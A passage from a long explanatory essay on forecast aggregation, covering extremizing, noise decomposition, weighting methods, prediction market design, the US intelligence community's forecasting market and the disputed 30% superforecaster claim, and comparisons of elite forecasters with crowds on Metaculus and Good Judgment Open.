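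Satopää and Ungar (2015) show that even a weighted average of forecasts does not pool the forecasters' separate information, so an average weighted by skill also needs extremizing.

Baron and colleagues used 80 yes-or-no questions from GJP's first season to estimate the best value of *a*. For each question, they split forecasters into two groups by how expert they rated themselves.

| Forecasters | Combined by | Best a | Reduction in Brier score |
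|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 21% |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 9% |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 29% |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 17% |

The pattern fits both explanations. Means need more extremizing than medians because of the lopsided errors, and the less expert group needs more than the more expert group because its members are missing more information. After extremizing, the less expert group's mean forecast was 6% more accurate than the more expert group's.

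The size of these gains is less trustworthy than the pattern. Baron and colleagues chose each value of a to suit the same questions they then scored. They also left out a question they considered misleading. The average forecast on that question was on the wrong side of 50%, and extremizing does the most damage on such questions.

### Bias, information and noise

How much of forecasters' error is noise, and how much comes from missing information? The model in *Bias, Information, Noise*, whose results for training and teamwork appeared earlier, gives an estimate. Satopää and colleagues assume that an event happens if the sum of all the relevant signals in the world, Z*, is above zero. A forecaster sees some of those signals, mixes in some irrelevant ones, and arrives at a personal sum, Z. The three components are then:

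- bias = the mean of Z minus the mean of Z*
- information = the covariance of Z and Z*
- noise = the variance of Z minus that covariance

The variance of Z* is set at 1, so information runs from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything. Satopää and colleagues worded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, which means that positive bias is a tendency to expect too much change. These are their estimates for forecasts made 30 days before questions resolved:

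| Group | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.02 |
| Trained ordinary teams | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Elite teams | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

The elite teams' bias is too close to zero to distinguish from none.

The effect of reducing noise depends on how much bias and information a forecaster has, so the researchers changed the three components in every possible order and averaged the results. Dividing the part due to noise by the total improvement gives its share:

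| Comparison | Improvement in individual Brier score | Share due to less noise |
|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 7% | 89% |
| Training teams | 12% | 82% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 14% | 59% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 18% | 45% |
| Elite teams against trained ordinary teams | 33% | 51% |
| Elite teams against untrained people working alone | 47% | 50% |

GJP's training worked almost entirely by making people's judgments less erratic, although GJP had designed it to reduce biases such as ignoring base rates. Being less erratic also explains about half of the superforecasters' advantage, although earlier accounts had stressed their skill at picking up clues that others missed.

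Some of that "noise" may be something else, because the model counts overconfidence as noise and could also count systematic errors that it doesn't describe. Satopää and colleagues tested the model on simulated data and found that it recovered the true values reasonably well. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, an earlier paper by Satopää with different coauthors, Pemantle and Ungar, holds that differences in information are often more important than noise in explaining why forecasts differ. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since what makes forecasters disagree need not be what makes them inaccurate. They lead to different formulas, though, because averaging is the right response to noise, while extremizing is a way to pool scattered information.

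The split also helps explain why a large crowd can't match the elite simply by averaging its forecasts. Averaging removes much of the crowd's noise but leaves the elite's advantages in bias and information, which together equal about 16% of the trained ordinary teams' individual score. That is roughly 0.046 on the 0 to 2 scale, close to the elite's lead of 0.047 in the fourth season's polls. The two figures are this close partly by luck, because they come from different sets of questions and different points in time.

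### Why the elite needed less extremizing

These estimates suggest several reasons GJP used 1.32 for the elite and 1.5 for the crowd. Elite forecasters' predictions were less noisy, so their averages were less distorted near the ends of the probability scale. Each elite forecaster also had more of the available information and shared it with teammates, which left less private information to pool.

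Bias probably mattered too. Only about 19% of the questions in the noise study ended in a change from the status quo. Ordinary forecasters overestimated the chance of change, but the elite did not. Most of the ordinary forecasters' probabilities of change were presumably below 50%, so extremizing lowered them and corrected some of the bias.

The full algorithm, including extremizing, also improved on the simple average by less in the elite teams (6%) than in the ordinary teams (11%). In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää and colleagues found that simple averages of superforecasters' forecasts did as well as algorithms trained on past results, except shortly before questions resolved. They infer that most of the remaining disagreement among superforecasters was noise. For untrained people working alone, averaging increased bias and lost some information, which cancelled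 more than a quarter of the gain from reducing noise. Adding more people barely helped, because a bigger crowd's average was still too close to 50%.

The elite market's prices were also not extreme enough, even though a price is not an average. Extremizing them with a = 1.32 improved the market's Brier score from 0.173 to 0.161. Atanasov and colleagues chose that value in advance because the algorithm for the elite teams used it and because it had worked best on market prices in the third season. The best value in hindsight was 1.75, which would have given a score of 0.158.

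The market's design may partly explain why its prices were not extreme enough. Buying 100 shares moved a price from 50 to about 60 and cost roughly 5,500 play dollars, more than half of a trader's starting money. By the market maker's formula, moving a price from 50 to 90 would have cost about 40,000. Even a trader who was sure the price was too low could not move it far alone. Atanasov and colleagues note that a different setting would have let the same money move prices further.

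### The forecast combination puzzle

Simple averages often beat averages that give better forecasters more weight, even though the weighted ones should be more accurate in theory. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. The usual explanation is that organisers have to estimate the weights from limited data, and errors in the weights can reduce accuracy more than ideal weights would improve it.

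If two judges' errors have variances of 0.6 and 1 and a correlation of 0.3, the best weighting gives the better judge 68% of the weight and has an expected squared error of 0.481. Equal weights give 0.516, which is only 7% worse. If the organiser overestimates the better judge and gives that judge 90%, the error rises to 0.538. Any weight on the better judge between 50% and 85% beats equal weighting, which leaves a wide margin for error. But an organiser with 400 judges must set 400 weights, many of them based on a few dozen questions, and some will be badly wrong.

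GJP's weights worked for the crowd partly because the project estimated a few general settings, such as how steeply weight should rise with accuracy, rather than a separate weight for each person. It estimated these settings from several hundred questions, using a statistical method that discourages extreme values. The weights also worked because the crowd's members differed a lot in skill and effort. Elite forecasters are more alike, so unequal weights can improve their combined forecast less.

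Choosing an elite panel is a crude way to weight forecasters, giving equal weight to those chosen and none to everyone else. This is fairly robust to errors in the track records, since the organiser needs to know only roughly who belongs near the top, but it discards whatever the others know.

### Weighting people by what they add

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, propose a less drastic alternative: weighting people by the contribution score described earlier. To calculate it, they score the crowd from 0 to 100 (100 minus 50 times the Brier score), recalculate the score without a given person, and average the difference over all the questions that person answered. People with negative contributions get no weight, and everyone else is weighted in proportion to their contribution.

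Suppose four people give an event a 40% chance, a fifth gives it 80%, and it happens. The average is 48% and the crowd scores 73. Without the fifth person, the average would be 40% and the score 64, so that person contributes +9. Without one of the other four, the average would be 50% and the score 75, so each of them contributes −2. If the event had not happened, the fifth person would have contributed −7. Disagreeing with the crowd therefore raises a person's contribution only if they tend to be right when they disagree.

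Budescu and Chen expected weighting forecasters by their contributions to beat weighting by track record because forecasters' errors are highly correlated. Nearly everyone scores well on an easy question and badly on a surprising one, so neither kind helps much in judging whose forecasts deserve more weight. They tested the method on a public forecasting site with 1,233 volunteers and 104 events, calculating contributions for the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions. The method beat the simple average and weights based on individual accuracy. They found similar results with 13 years of professional economic forecasts collected by the European Central Bank.

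Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) also applied the method to data from a multiyear geopolitical tournament. Chen reports in slides that it works best when the crowd has some expertise from training or working in teams.

In practice, contribution weighting excludes the people who make the average worse, rather than everyone below the top 2%. Organizers could also use it to choose a small panel whose members don't all make the same mistakes. However, contributions are hard to measure in a large crowd. One person among 400 can move a simple average by at most a quarter of a percentage point, and ten questions is a small sample for detecting an effect of that size. The method may also reward overconfidence. If the crowd's average is too close to 50%, someone who habitually says 90% when the evidence supports 80% can improve it without knowing anything the others don't.

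### When extremizing backfires

Extremizing makes a group's forecast worse when the members have the same information. In ten-person crowds made up almost entirely of teammates, Satopää and colleagues found that a method designed to pool private information did worse than a simple average on a transformed scale, because it treated some of the teammates' noise as information. Recalibrating the average, which includes extremizing it, also added noise to forecasts made long before questions resolved, particularly those of untrained teams.

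Extremizing also does harm when forecasters are already too bold. Baron and colleagues later found cases in which the best value of a was below 1, meaning the average needed to move towards 50%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) calls this anti-extremizing. Even superforecasters were too bold in roughly the last ten days before a question resolved, when their forecasts of change became too low. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some were gambling for first place by entering 0%. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance but says 0.5% improves their score by 0.005 if it doesn't happen and worsens it by 0.175 if it does.

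Extremizing can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. GJP's formula moves every forecast away from 50%, but *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* says the correct adjustment is away from the prior probability, meaning what forecasters would have said before seeing any specific evidence. If 19% of events like this one happen and a group says 30%, its evidence has made the event seem more likely. With a = 1.5, GJP's formula lowers the forecast to 22%, while extremizing away from 19% raises it to 37%. GJP's version worked anyway, probably because ordinary forecasters expected too much change. The same setting could make forecasts less accurate in a field where change is common or where forecasters underestimate it.

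The right amount of extremizing is also hard to know in advance. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the method adds a number that analysts must choose and may fit too closely to past results. In GJP's markets of the same type, the best value was 1.32 for ordinary traders in the third season and 1.75 for elite traders in the fourth. A new panel has no past results from which to estimate a value. Satopää and colleagues suggest that organisers of a new panel give everyone the same base rates and background information before asking for forecasts. The remaining disagreement should then be mostly noise, which averaging can remove without extremizing.

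## Prediction markets and the intelligence community's own market

A prediction market weights forecasters without anyone choosing the weights. Traders who are often right accumulate money, which lets them move prices further than traders whose losses have left them with little to trade. In theory, this makes both an elite panel and a weighting algorithm unnecessary. GJP tested markets against polls several times. The US intelligence agencies also ran their own market, which figures in a famous claim that superforecasters beat professional analysts by 30%.

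### Two ways to set a price

In a continuous double auction, traders buy from and sell to one another. One might offer to buy at $40 and another to sell at $46, and no trade happens until someone accepts an offer. GJP showed its traders the six highest offers to buy and the six lowest offers to sell on each question. The design works badly when few people are trading. For example, the last sale may have been at $55 two weeks ago, and someone with news that should lower the price may find nobody to trade with.

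Robin Hanson's automated design, the logarithmic market scoring rule, solves this problem with a program that is always willing to trade. The price of a "yes" contract depends on Y and N, the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts that traders have bought so far:

price = $100 × e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

The constant b determines how many contracts it takes to move the price, and GJP set it at 250. At the start, Y and N are both zero, so the price is $50. In an example from Atanasov and colleagues, a trader then buys 100 "yes" contracts, which raises e^(Y/b) from 1 to about 1.49 and the price to $59.87. Because the price climbs during the purchase, the trader pays about $55 per contract on average.

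If the event happens, those contracts are worth $10,000, and the trader makes about $4,500. That profit equals $100 × b × ln(0.5987/0.5). In general, a trader who moves the market's probability from p to q earns 100b × ln(q/p) if the event happens and 100b × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it does not. These amounts are proportional to the difference between the two forecasts' logarithmic scores, hence the "logarithmic" in the name. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, like the Brier score, so traders can expect to earn most by moving the price to the probability they believe is correct. The organiser covers the program's losses, which on a yes-or-no question can't exceed 100b × ln 2, or about 17,300 play dollars.

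GJP compared the two designs in its third season by randomly assigning 664 people to an auction and 679 to an automated market. Both attracted about 300 orders per question. Over 147 questions, the automated market was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.211 compared with 0.245 for the auction, a 14% difference (p = 0.02). The two did about equally well on busy questions, and the auction did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders. The auction fell behind mainly in the early part of a question's trading period. Atanasov and colleagues describe these patterns as exploratory. Traders chose their own questions, and the number of traders explained only about 3% of the variation in the gap.

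Thin trading is a particular risk for a small elite. In the auction, the median question attracted 80 traders, roughly one in nine of those assigned to it. At that rate, about 14 of the 122 members of the fourth season's elite market would have traded on a typical question. Their good result came from an automated market, and an auction among so few people might well have done worse.

### Markets against polls

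*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, the largest randomized test of markets against polls, found that market prices beat the simple average of poll forecasts in both seasons but lost to team polls combined by an algorithm. The markets were auctions, and the polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions. Tetlock told Penn Almanac that, according to theory, markets should "always win." The analysis excluded superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, so the polls' win did not depend on elite forecasters.

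Neither comparison is quite fair. Stale forecasts make a simple average less accurate, while a market price changes whenever somebody trades on fresh news. The algorithm removed that disadvantage, but it was compared with the weaker type of market. When GJP compared team polls with automated markets in the fourth season, the polls' lead was small enough to be due to chance. The polls' victory is therefore best read as a result about play-money auctions with a few hundred traders.

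Markets and polls also give participants different tasks, and *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) isolated that difference by using the same people for both. It studied 535 traders in GJP's third-season auction, who had to state a probability for the event before each order went through. The researchers then combined these stated beliefs as if they had come from a poll and compared them with the market's prices on 113 yes-or-no questions.

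| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Newest 20% of beliefs only | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| The same, weighted and extremized | 0.210 |
| Average of the price and the line above | 0.210 |

The fully processed beliefs scored 7% better than the market price, which could be chance (p = 0.15). Averaging them with the price gave the same score, but the improvement over the price was statistically significant (p = 0.004), and the average did better than the price on 85% of the questions. The evidence for the average is stronger because it stays closer to the price, so its advantage varies less from question to question.

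Traders therefore had information that their trades did not fully reflect. Their stated beliefs were most useful when a question had months to run or when buyers and sellers were far apart on price. Just before a question resolved, the price tended to be the better forecast. Dana and colleagues found that the extra information did not come from people whose orders had gone unfilled. Miscalibrated prices were not the main explanation either, because the beliefs' early advantage lay mostly in discrimination, the ability to separate events that happen from those that don't.

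An organisation that already runs a market can easily improve its forecasts by asking traders for a probability. Asking only during the first 30 days of each question would have lowered the score to 0.218, achieving about half of the full gain. It's less clear that the market was unnecessary, because everyone who stated a belief could see the current price.

The same data show that a market's effective crowd can be much smaller than its number of traders. The ten most active of the 535 traders placed a third of all orders, and the top 50 placed 60%, so this market was closer to a panel of 50 than to a crowd of 500. Those 50 had selected themselves by how much they liked trading, and activity is a poor substitute for a track record. That may be why restricting a market to proven traders still helped in the fourth season.

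### The analysts' market

The intelligence agencies' market opened in 2010 on a classified network. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on it. They traded in points because real money might have created conflicts of interest.

Few of the forecasters' colleagues used the market's results. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the intelligence agencies, took over the market for a time, then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a permanent service was outside the agency's research mission, and the funding ran out in 2020.

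Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why such forecasts had not caught on. Sixty per cent mentioned bureaucratic politics, such as the lack of any career incentive for analysts to use the forecasts. Fifty-six per cent said decision-makers had little interest in probabilities, and 48% said people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% mentioned difficulty of use or opaque methods. The researchers found many of the interviewees through forecasting projects, so a typical analyst might have given different reasons, including some less flattering to the forecasts.

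According to a 2026 column in Jewish World Review, Ukraine's intelligence services receive forecasts from 20,000 volunteers around the world through a prediction poll that the Swedish Defence Research Agency runs.

### Where the 30% came from

The claim that superforecasters outperformed intelligence analysts first appeared in a *Washington Post* column, *More Chatter Than Needed* (Ignatius, 2013). Citing an unnamed participant in the project, Ignatius reported that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepted communications and other secret material.

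Later versions are less careful. Penn Today reports that superforecasters' combined forecasts beat those of the intelligence community by about 30%. Atanasov and colleagues write that elite forecasters in team polls were more accurate than analysts with classified information. Their source is a working paper from 2015 by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, with Hartman, Comstock and Baumgarten. (This is not the Goldstein of the fantasy soccer study.)

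The working paper covers 139 questions from ACE's third season that also ran on the analysts' market. The market's Brier score was about 0.23. The best of GJP's methods scored about 0.15, which is 34.7% better based on the unrounded scores. That method weighted and extremized forecasts from GJP's polls, whose participants included superforecasters and a much larger number of ordinary volunteers.

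The paper does not compare superforecasters with analysts, and neither group in it is a small elite. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a critical 2022 review by the consultancy Arb Research, at first mistakenly described the winning method as "superforecasters". Arb corrected the wording after readers objected, and Good Judgment later confirmed that the working paper had no pool made up only of superforecasters.

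The working paper can't be the column's source either, at least not in its final form. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, the two Good Judgment employees, point out that fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when the column appeared in November 2013. They suggest the column may have relied on second-season data, but they don't know. In the discussion under the Arb review, Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on government forecasting, says that somebody leaked ACE results to Ignatius and that the agencies never denied the figure. The column also refers to the average analyst, whereas the working paper scores the market price, which combines many analysts' views, so a group can easily beat the average analyst by 30% and still lose to the analysts' market.

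### What explains the gap

GJP ran its own market that season, and its volunteers did about as well in it as the analysts did in theirs. AI Impacts quotes Tetlock as saying that GJP beat the analysts' market by 25% or 30%, about the same margin by which superforecasters were beating GJP's own market. These similar margins are consistent with the two markets being about equally accurate. The simple average of GJP's poll forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market, according to the Arb review.

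A tie is still remarkable, given that one group had access to secret intelligence and the other mostly read the news. But it changes the explanation for the 34.7% gap. The Arb researchers attribute part of the gap to how GJP combined its forecasts, and suspect that the analysts would have closed much of it if somebody had polled them and applied the same algorithm.

They probably give the algorithm too much credit. One of them describes GJP's market and polls as drawing on roughly the same pool of people, but all 126 of that season's active superforecasters were in the polls and none were in the markets. The polls also had teams. When Dana and colleagues applied a similar algorithm to the beliefs of people who were all in one market, it beat the price by only 7%. An algorithm might help the analysts more than it helped those traders, but 7% is far less than 35%, and elite forecasters and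 teamwork probably account for much of the difference.

Another complaint is that Seth Goldstein's team picked GJP's best method after seeing the results, and the best of many methods usually does well partly by luck. But according to the working paper, several other GJP methods came within 2% of the best one, so picking it afterward can't account for much of the gap.

The scoring may also have given GJP's polls a slight advantage. GJP averaged daily scores, so the first day's forecast counted for a tenth of the final score if the event ended the question on day ten, but only a hundredth if the question ran for 100 days. This gave forecasters a reason to overstate the chance of anything that could happen early. The working paper used the same measure GJP used to reward its poll forecasters, but neither market rewarded its traders that way.

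Ruhl objects that intelligence analysts specialise but could trade on any question in the market. An expert on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble, perhaps as a break from work. Ruhl also cites experiments in which people gave secret information more weight than public information because they assumed it was better. Analysts may therefore have trusted classified information too much. A classified market can also admit only people with clearances, which makes it harder to find enough active traders.

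These objections weaken the study as evidence about expertise, but they don't change the practical finding that GJP's whole system, with its training, teams, superforecasters and algorithm, forecast these questions much better than the system the agencies were using. Outsiders can't analyze the comparison much further because the analysts' data are secret. Even Good Judgment says it doesn't know which 139 of the season's 161 questions the study used.

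In their reply to the debate, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler concede that no data compare individual superforecasters with individual analysts. They note that in the fourth season, the elite market and the same pooled algorithm were statistically tied. If the algorithm beat the analysts' market by 34.7% one year and tied the elite market the next, an elite market would presumably have beaten the analysts' market too.

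This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks the analysts lost only because they were in a market. It is less reliable as an estimate of the margin, because it combines two sets of questions and treats the lack of a significant difference as equality. Another estimate is lower. GJP's ordinary market roughly tied with the analysts' market in the third season, and the elite market beat GJP's ordinary market by 20% in the fourth. This estimate also combines two years, but it compares only markets, so 20% seems a safer guess than 35%.

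### The market against written reports

Analysts mostly write reports and rarely put numbers in them. When other researchers found that Canadian intelligence analysts made well-calibrated forecasts, Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, worried about "apple-orange comparisons" with earlier studies of experts. Comparing a report with a market price is even harder because someone must first turn the report's prose into a probability.

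Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, tried to compare the analysts' market with 99 forecasts from 41 reports, each written jointly by analysts from several agencies. If a report warned that a country faced a growing risk of widespread violence, for example, the researchers would post a question on the market about whether a clash would cause at least 100 deaths by a given date. Five experienced analysts who did not use the market assessed the reports, with one to four of them assigned to each question. Each gave their own probability, then read the report and estimated the probability it implied.

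The market's forecasts missed the outcome by 0.302 on average, and the probabilities drawn from the reports missed by 0.416. The gap was just as wide on 28 questions that kept the reports' vague wording, so precise thresholds that the reports' authors had never considered don't explain it. The market had newer information, since the questions were posted 13 to 237 days after the reports were published. But its lead was smallest after the longest delays, and when readers adjusted the reports' forecasts for later events, the error fell only to 0.394.

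Vague writing was part of the problem. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, readers' interpretations of the same report differed by at least 50 percentage points.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, argues that the readers were partly reporting their own opinions. Their personal forecasts correlated at 0.52 with the probabilities they drew from the reports, and the readers with the most accurate personal forecasts also drew the most accurate probabilities from the reports. The readers' first personal forecasts, made alone and before opening the report, had a Brier score of 0.194, against 0.188 for the market. After they read the reports, their personal forecasts scored 0.150, though that lead over the market could be chance (p = 0.09).

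Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, reply that a reader's personal forecast and interpretation of a report will inevitably correlate somewhat, because both are forecasts of the same event. Someone who predicts next year's monthly temperatures in Toronto and then copies out a website's predictions will produce two similar lists without any bias. To account for this, they compared each reader's interpretations with other readers' personal forecasts, which couldn't have influenced those interpretations. The correlation was 0.26 between different readers and 0.43 within the same reader. The difference between the squared correlations suggests that personal opinion explains about 12% of the variation in interpretations. They also say they set out to measure reports as readers understand them, so misreadings are part of the result.

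That addresses most of the charge of bias but not the tie between the readers and the market, which depends on the choice of score. By the plain distance that Stastny and Lehner used, the readers' first forecasts missed by 0.371, clearly worse than the market's 0.302. By the Brier score, which is the better measure because it rewards honest probabilities, a few experienced people working alone matched a market with several hundred regular traders. The readers' Brier score of 0.194 is an average of their individual scores, and averaging their forecasts on each question instead would have kept it the same or improved it. With only five readers, whose individual scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, the result is better evidence of how much analysts differ than of how good a typical one is.

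Mandel proposes a cleaner trial: some analysts would answer a set of questions by their usual methods while the market forecast the same questions. The agencies could add a third group made up of the market's most accurate traders. The top 2% of the market's 4,300 participants would have been about 86 people, all with security clearances. Their results would show whether the agencies needed outside superforecasters.

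## Professional forecasters against open crowds on public platforms

Metaculus and Good Judgment Open are public websites where anyone can forecast for free. The companies behind them also sell forecasts by a small group of their best people, so each company has both a crowd and an elite. The evidence from these sites is messier than GJP's, because nobody assigned users to groups at random and most of the people who published comparisons had a stake in the result. In one case, a few proven forecasters failed to beat the crowd.

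### How the two sites work

On Metaculus, users enter a probability and can change it until the question closes. The site combines their forecasts into the Community Prediction, as Metaculus' *FAQ* explains. It keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n. The Community Prediction is the weighted median, meaning the probability with half of the weight on either side. Half the weight falls on the newest 18 forecasts when a question has 200 forecasters, and on the newest three when it has ten.

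The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age. If ten people forecast on one afternoon and never return, their median stays the same for as long as the question is open. Metaculus now limits this problem by automatically withdrawing any forecast that its owner doesn't update or confirm within, by default, 10% of the question's lifetime, or about ten weeks on a two-year question.

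Until November 2024, the site also produced a second combined forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted people by track record and extremized the result. Its advantage varied a lot. On questions that resolved in 2021 it scored 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction. On questions about AI, the scores were 0.160 and 0.210, according to *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information*. (These scores are on the 0 to 1 scale, so they need doubling for comparison with GJP's.)

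Good Judgment Open lets people forecast, track their accuracy and compare themselves with others. Good Judgment's superforecasters use a separate platform (Karvetski, 2021, *Superforecasters*).

### How the companies choose their professionals

Metaculus requires its Pro Forecasters to have at least 75 resolved questions, a year of experience and forecasts in several subjects. It ranks candidates by a weighted average of their places on three leaderboards. The one with the most weight compares each person's accuracy with other forecasters'. Another compares it with chance and, as Metaculus explains, adds up scores across questions, so it rewards people who answer many of them. The third is for written comments. Metaculus also wants people who will disagree with their colleagues politely, which might make a panel's errors a little less correlated.

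When choosing superforecasters, Good Judgment looks most closely at average accuracy per question, but also considers the quality of people's comments and how well they get on with others, according to a statement Bayesian quotes in *Will I (@Bayesian) be a superforecaster before 2027?* People who consistently outperform the crowd become eligible for an annual selection, and those selected become superforecasters if they pass a three-month probation. The same discussion includes a complaint that this leaves a lot of room for the company's subjective judgment.

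Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* stresses that Metaculus' Pros are not superforecasters, because superforecasting is a team-based process and not just a word for being good at forecasting. The company has an obvious commercial reason to make this distinction, but the distinction matters because a result about ten people with good records may not apply to ten people who also work together.

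### The best few against everyone on Metaculus

A Metaculus employee tested whether the site would have forecast past yes-or-no questions better by using only its most accomplished users. For each question, the employee ranked everyone who had forecast on it by their reputation when the question opened, then recalculated the Community Prediction from the forecasts of the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30.

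Reputation was a score Metaculus used internally. Newcomers started at −0.5. Each time a question resolved, the site rescaled the points participants had earned on it to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, then updated each person's average.

The employee also calculated a forecast for the remaining users, for random groups, and for everyone except the lowest-ranked few. Each forecast used the same recency-weighted median, so the forecasts differed only in whose predictions they included.

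| Number of top users | Compared with the remaining users |
|---|---|
| 5 | Worse at every crowd size |
| 10 to 15 | Better on some questions with smaller crowds |
| 20 to 30 | Better on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, worse on those with more |

No group of top users clearly beat the Community Prediction, which combines the whole crowd's forecasts, including their own. On questions with at least 100 forecasters, the top users did worse than the whole crowd on average. The Metaculus Prediction, which gave better forecasters more weight without excluding anyone, did best in most comparisons. Its lead over the Community Prediction may have been smaller on questions with many forecasters.

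Random groups did much worse than equally large groups of top users, so reputation did reflect some forecasting skill. But removing the 5 to 30 users with the lowest reputations made the crowd's forecast slightly worse, which surprised the employee. Newcomers start with a negative score, so this may have removed more newcomers than bad forecasters.

The boundary at 200 forecasters is approximate. The employee averaged scores over all questions with at least 50 forecasters, then at least 100, and so on up to 600, so the sets overlap. There are 1,033 questions with at least 50 forecasters, 175 with at least 200, and 27 with at least 600. The employee compared six group sizes at twelve cutoffs and gave no margins of error, so some of the narrow wins and losses are probably due to chance. The employee also disclosed a conflict of interest, because the company runs a crowd forecasting site, though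 it also sells its Pros' forecasts.

### Why ACE came out differently

Atanasov and colleagues found that two elite teams with 24 to 28 members beat more than 300 ordinary forecasters in ACE's fourth season. On Metaculus, 30 top users did not beat a crowd of 200.

Part of the conflict between the GJP and Metaculus results disappears when the same comparison is made on both. GJP had taken its elite out of the crowd. In the equivalent Metaculus comparison, between top users and the remaining users, groups of 20 to 30 top users did win on questions with smaller crowds. The top users never clearly beat the Metaculus crowd that included them, but GJP's elite did not clearly beat a crowd that included it either, according to Good Judgment's own checks.

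The Metaculus groups were also less select than GJP's top 2%. In a crowd of 50, the top 10 are the top 20%, and the top 30 are more than half. If scores are normally distributed, the top 20% average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.4 for GJP's elite. But weaker selection can't explain the results on the largest questions, where the top 30 of 600 forecasters were the top 5% and still lost to the other 570.

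Stale forecasts probably explain more, because they hurt opposite sides in the two studies. In ACE they counted against the ordinary volunteers, who seldom updated. On Metaculus, recency weighting protects a large crowd from this problem. Among 200 people, the 18 newest forecasts may all be from the past week. Among ten top users, the three newest may be months old, which leaves the median out of date. The employee gave the example of ten very good forecasters who spend one afternoon on a question that stays open for two years. They might beat 200 people that afternoon but lose over the two years.

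One reader of the analysis thought recency weighting might explain the entire effect, or even more than all of it, and the employee agreed that it probably explained a sizable part. The reader suggested comparing the groups only when many people had recently updated. That would be a much better test of who forecasts well, but a buyer who needs a current probability every day also has reason to care who keeps updating.

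Reputation was also a rougher measure of skill than GJP's Brier scores. It depended on Metaculus' old points system, which typically gave fewer points to people who forecast late in a question's life than to those who forecast early, regardless of the quality of their forecasts. Reputation therefore partly rewarded forecasting early and often. Metaculus has since replaced those points with other scores.

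The top users also had none of the advantages GJP gave its elite. Nobody paid them or put them in a team, and they didn't know anyone had selected them, so they had no title to live up to. They could usually see the Community Prediction, which probably made their errors more like everyone else's. In one respect, the Metaculus analysis is more informative than ACE, because it shows what happens when an organiser selects people and changes nothing else. On that evidence, picking names from a leaderboard improves accuracy much less than building an elite team.

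### Superforecasters against Good Judgment Open

Good Judgment's comparison of its superforecasters with its public site has most of what the Metaculus test lacked. Karvetski, who wrote it for the company, used 108 questions that appeared on both platforms over six years. They covered elections, economics, COVID-19 and other geopolitical events, and stayed open an average of 214 days.

| | Superforecasters | Good Judgment Open users |
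|---|---|---|
| People | 219 | 14,179 |
| Forecasts per person on each question | almost 11 | 2.8 |
| Average individual score | 0.166 | 0.259 |
| Score of the combined forecast | 0.146 | 0.195 |
| Average calibration gap | 1.4 points | 6.8 points |
| Typical spread between forecasts on the same day | 4.6 points | 10.2 points |

These numbers imply that a typical question had about 50 superforecasters and 350 public users. The superforecasters' lead was 36% for individuals but 25% for combined forecasts, because combining cut the public users' error by a quarter and the superforecasters' by an eighth. In absolute terms, the lead in combined forecasts was 0.049, close to the 0.047 from ACE's fourth-season polls.

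Karvetski's method handles stale forecasts better than the Metaculus analysis did, because it compares individual forecasts that both groups made on the same question on the same day. Old forecasts therefore can't explain the gap between individuals. The comparison covered 16,358 question-days, on which superforecasters made about 3 forecasts on average and public users between 5 and 6. If the combined forecasts used only that day's entries, the comparison was between two small groups, and the public site didn't benefit from its size. An average of the latest forecasts from all 350 users might have done better, or worse if many were out of date.

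The 16,358 days also come from only 108 questions, and forecasts on consecutive days nearly repeat the same test. A long question on which the superforecasters were right could count hundreds of times. Karvetski calls the difference significant but gives no margin of error for the combined scores. Anyone with the data could estimate that margin by resampling whole questions.

Even so, the comparison supports the ACE result with a different set of questions. It doesn't isolate the effect of skill, because the company's superforecasters were professionals and the public users were volunteers who answered fewer than three of the questions each. It also doesn't show whether a crowd that included the superforecasters would have done as well as they did alone.

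### Metaculus' Pros against its community

Metaculus set up a direct comparison in October 2022, the Forecasting Our World in Data tournament, with a grant from the FTX Future Fund. Nearly 20 Pros forecast measures of progress in a private space while the public forecast on the open site. The two groups shared twenty questions on subjects such as carbon emissions, nuclear stockpiles and the computing power used to train AI. For each question, forecasters predicted values for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122.

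Metaculus reports that more than 2,000 forecasters could take part, but an average of only 19 people answered each public question. At least 10 Pros answered every question in their set. The tournament therefore mostly compared proven forecasters with a group of similar size that had no entry requirement.

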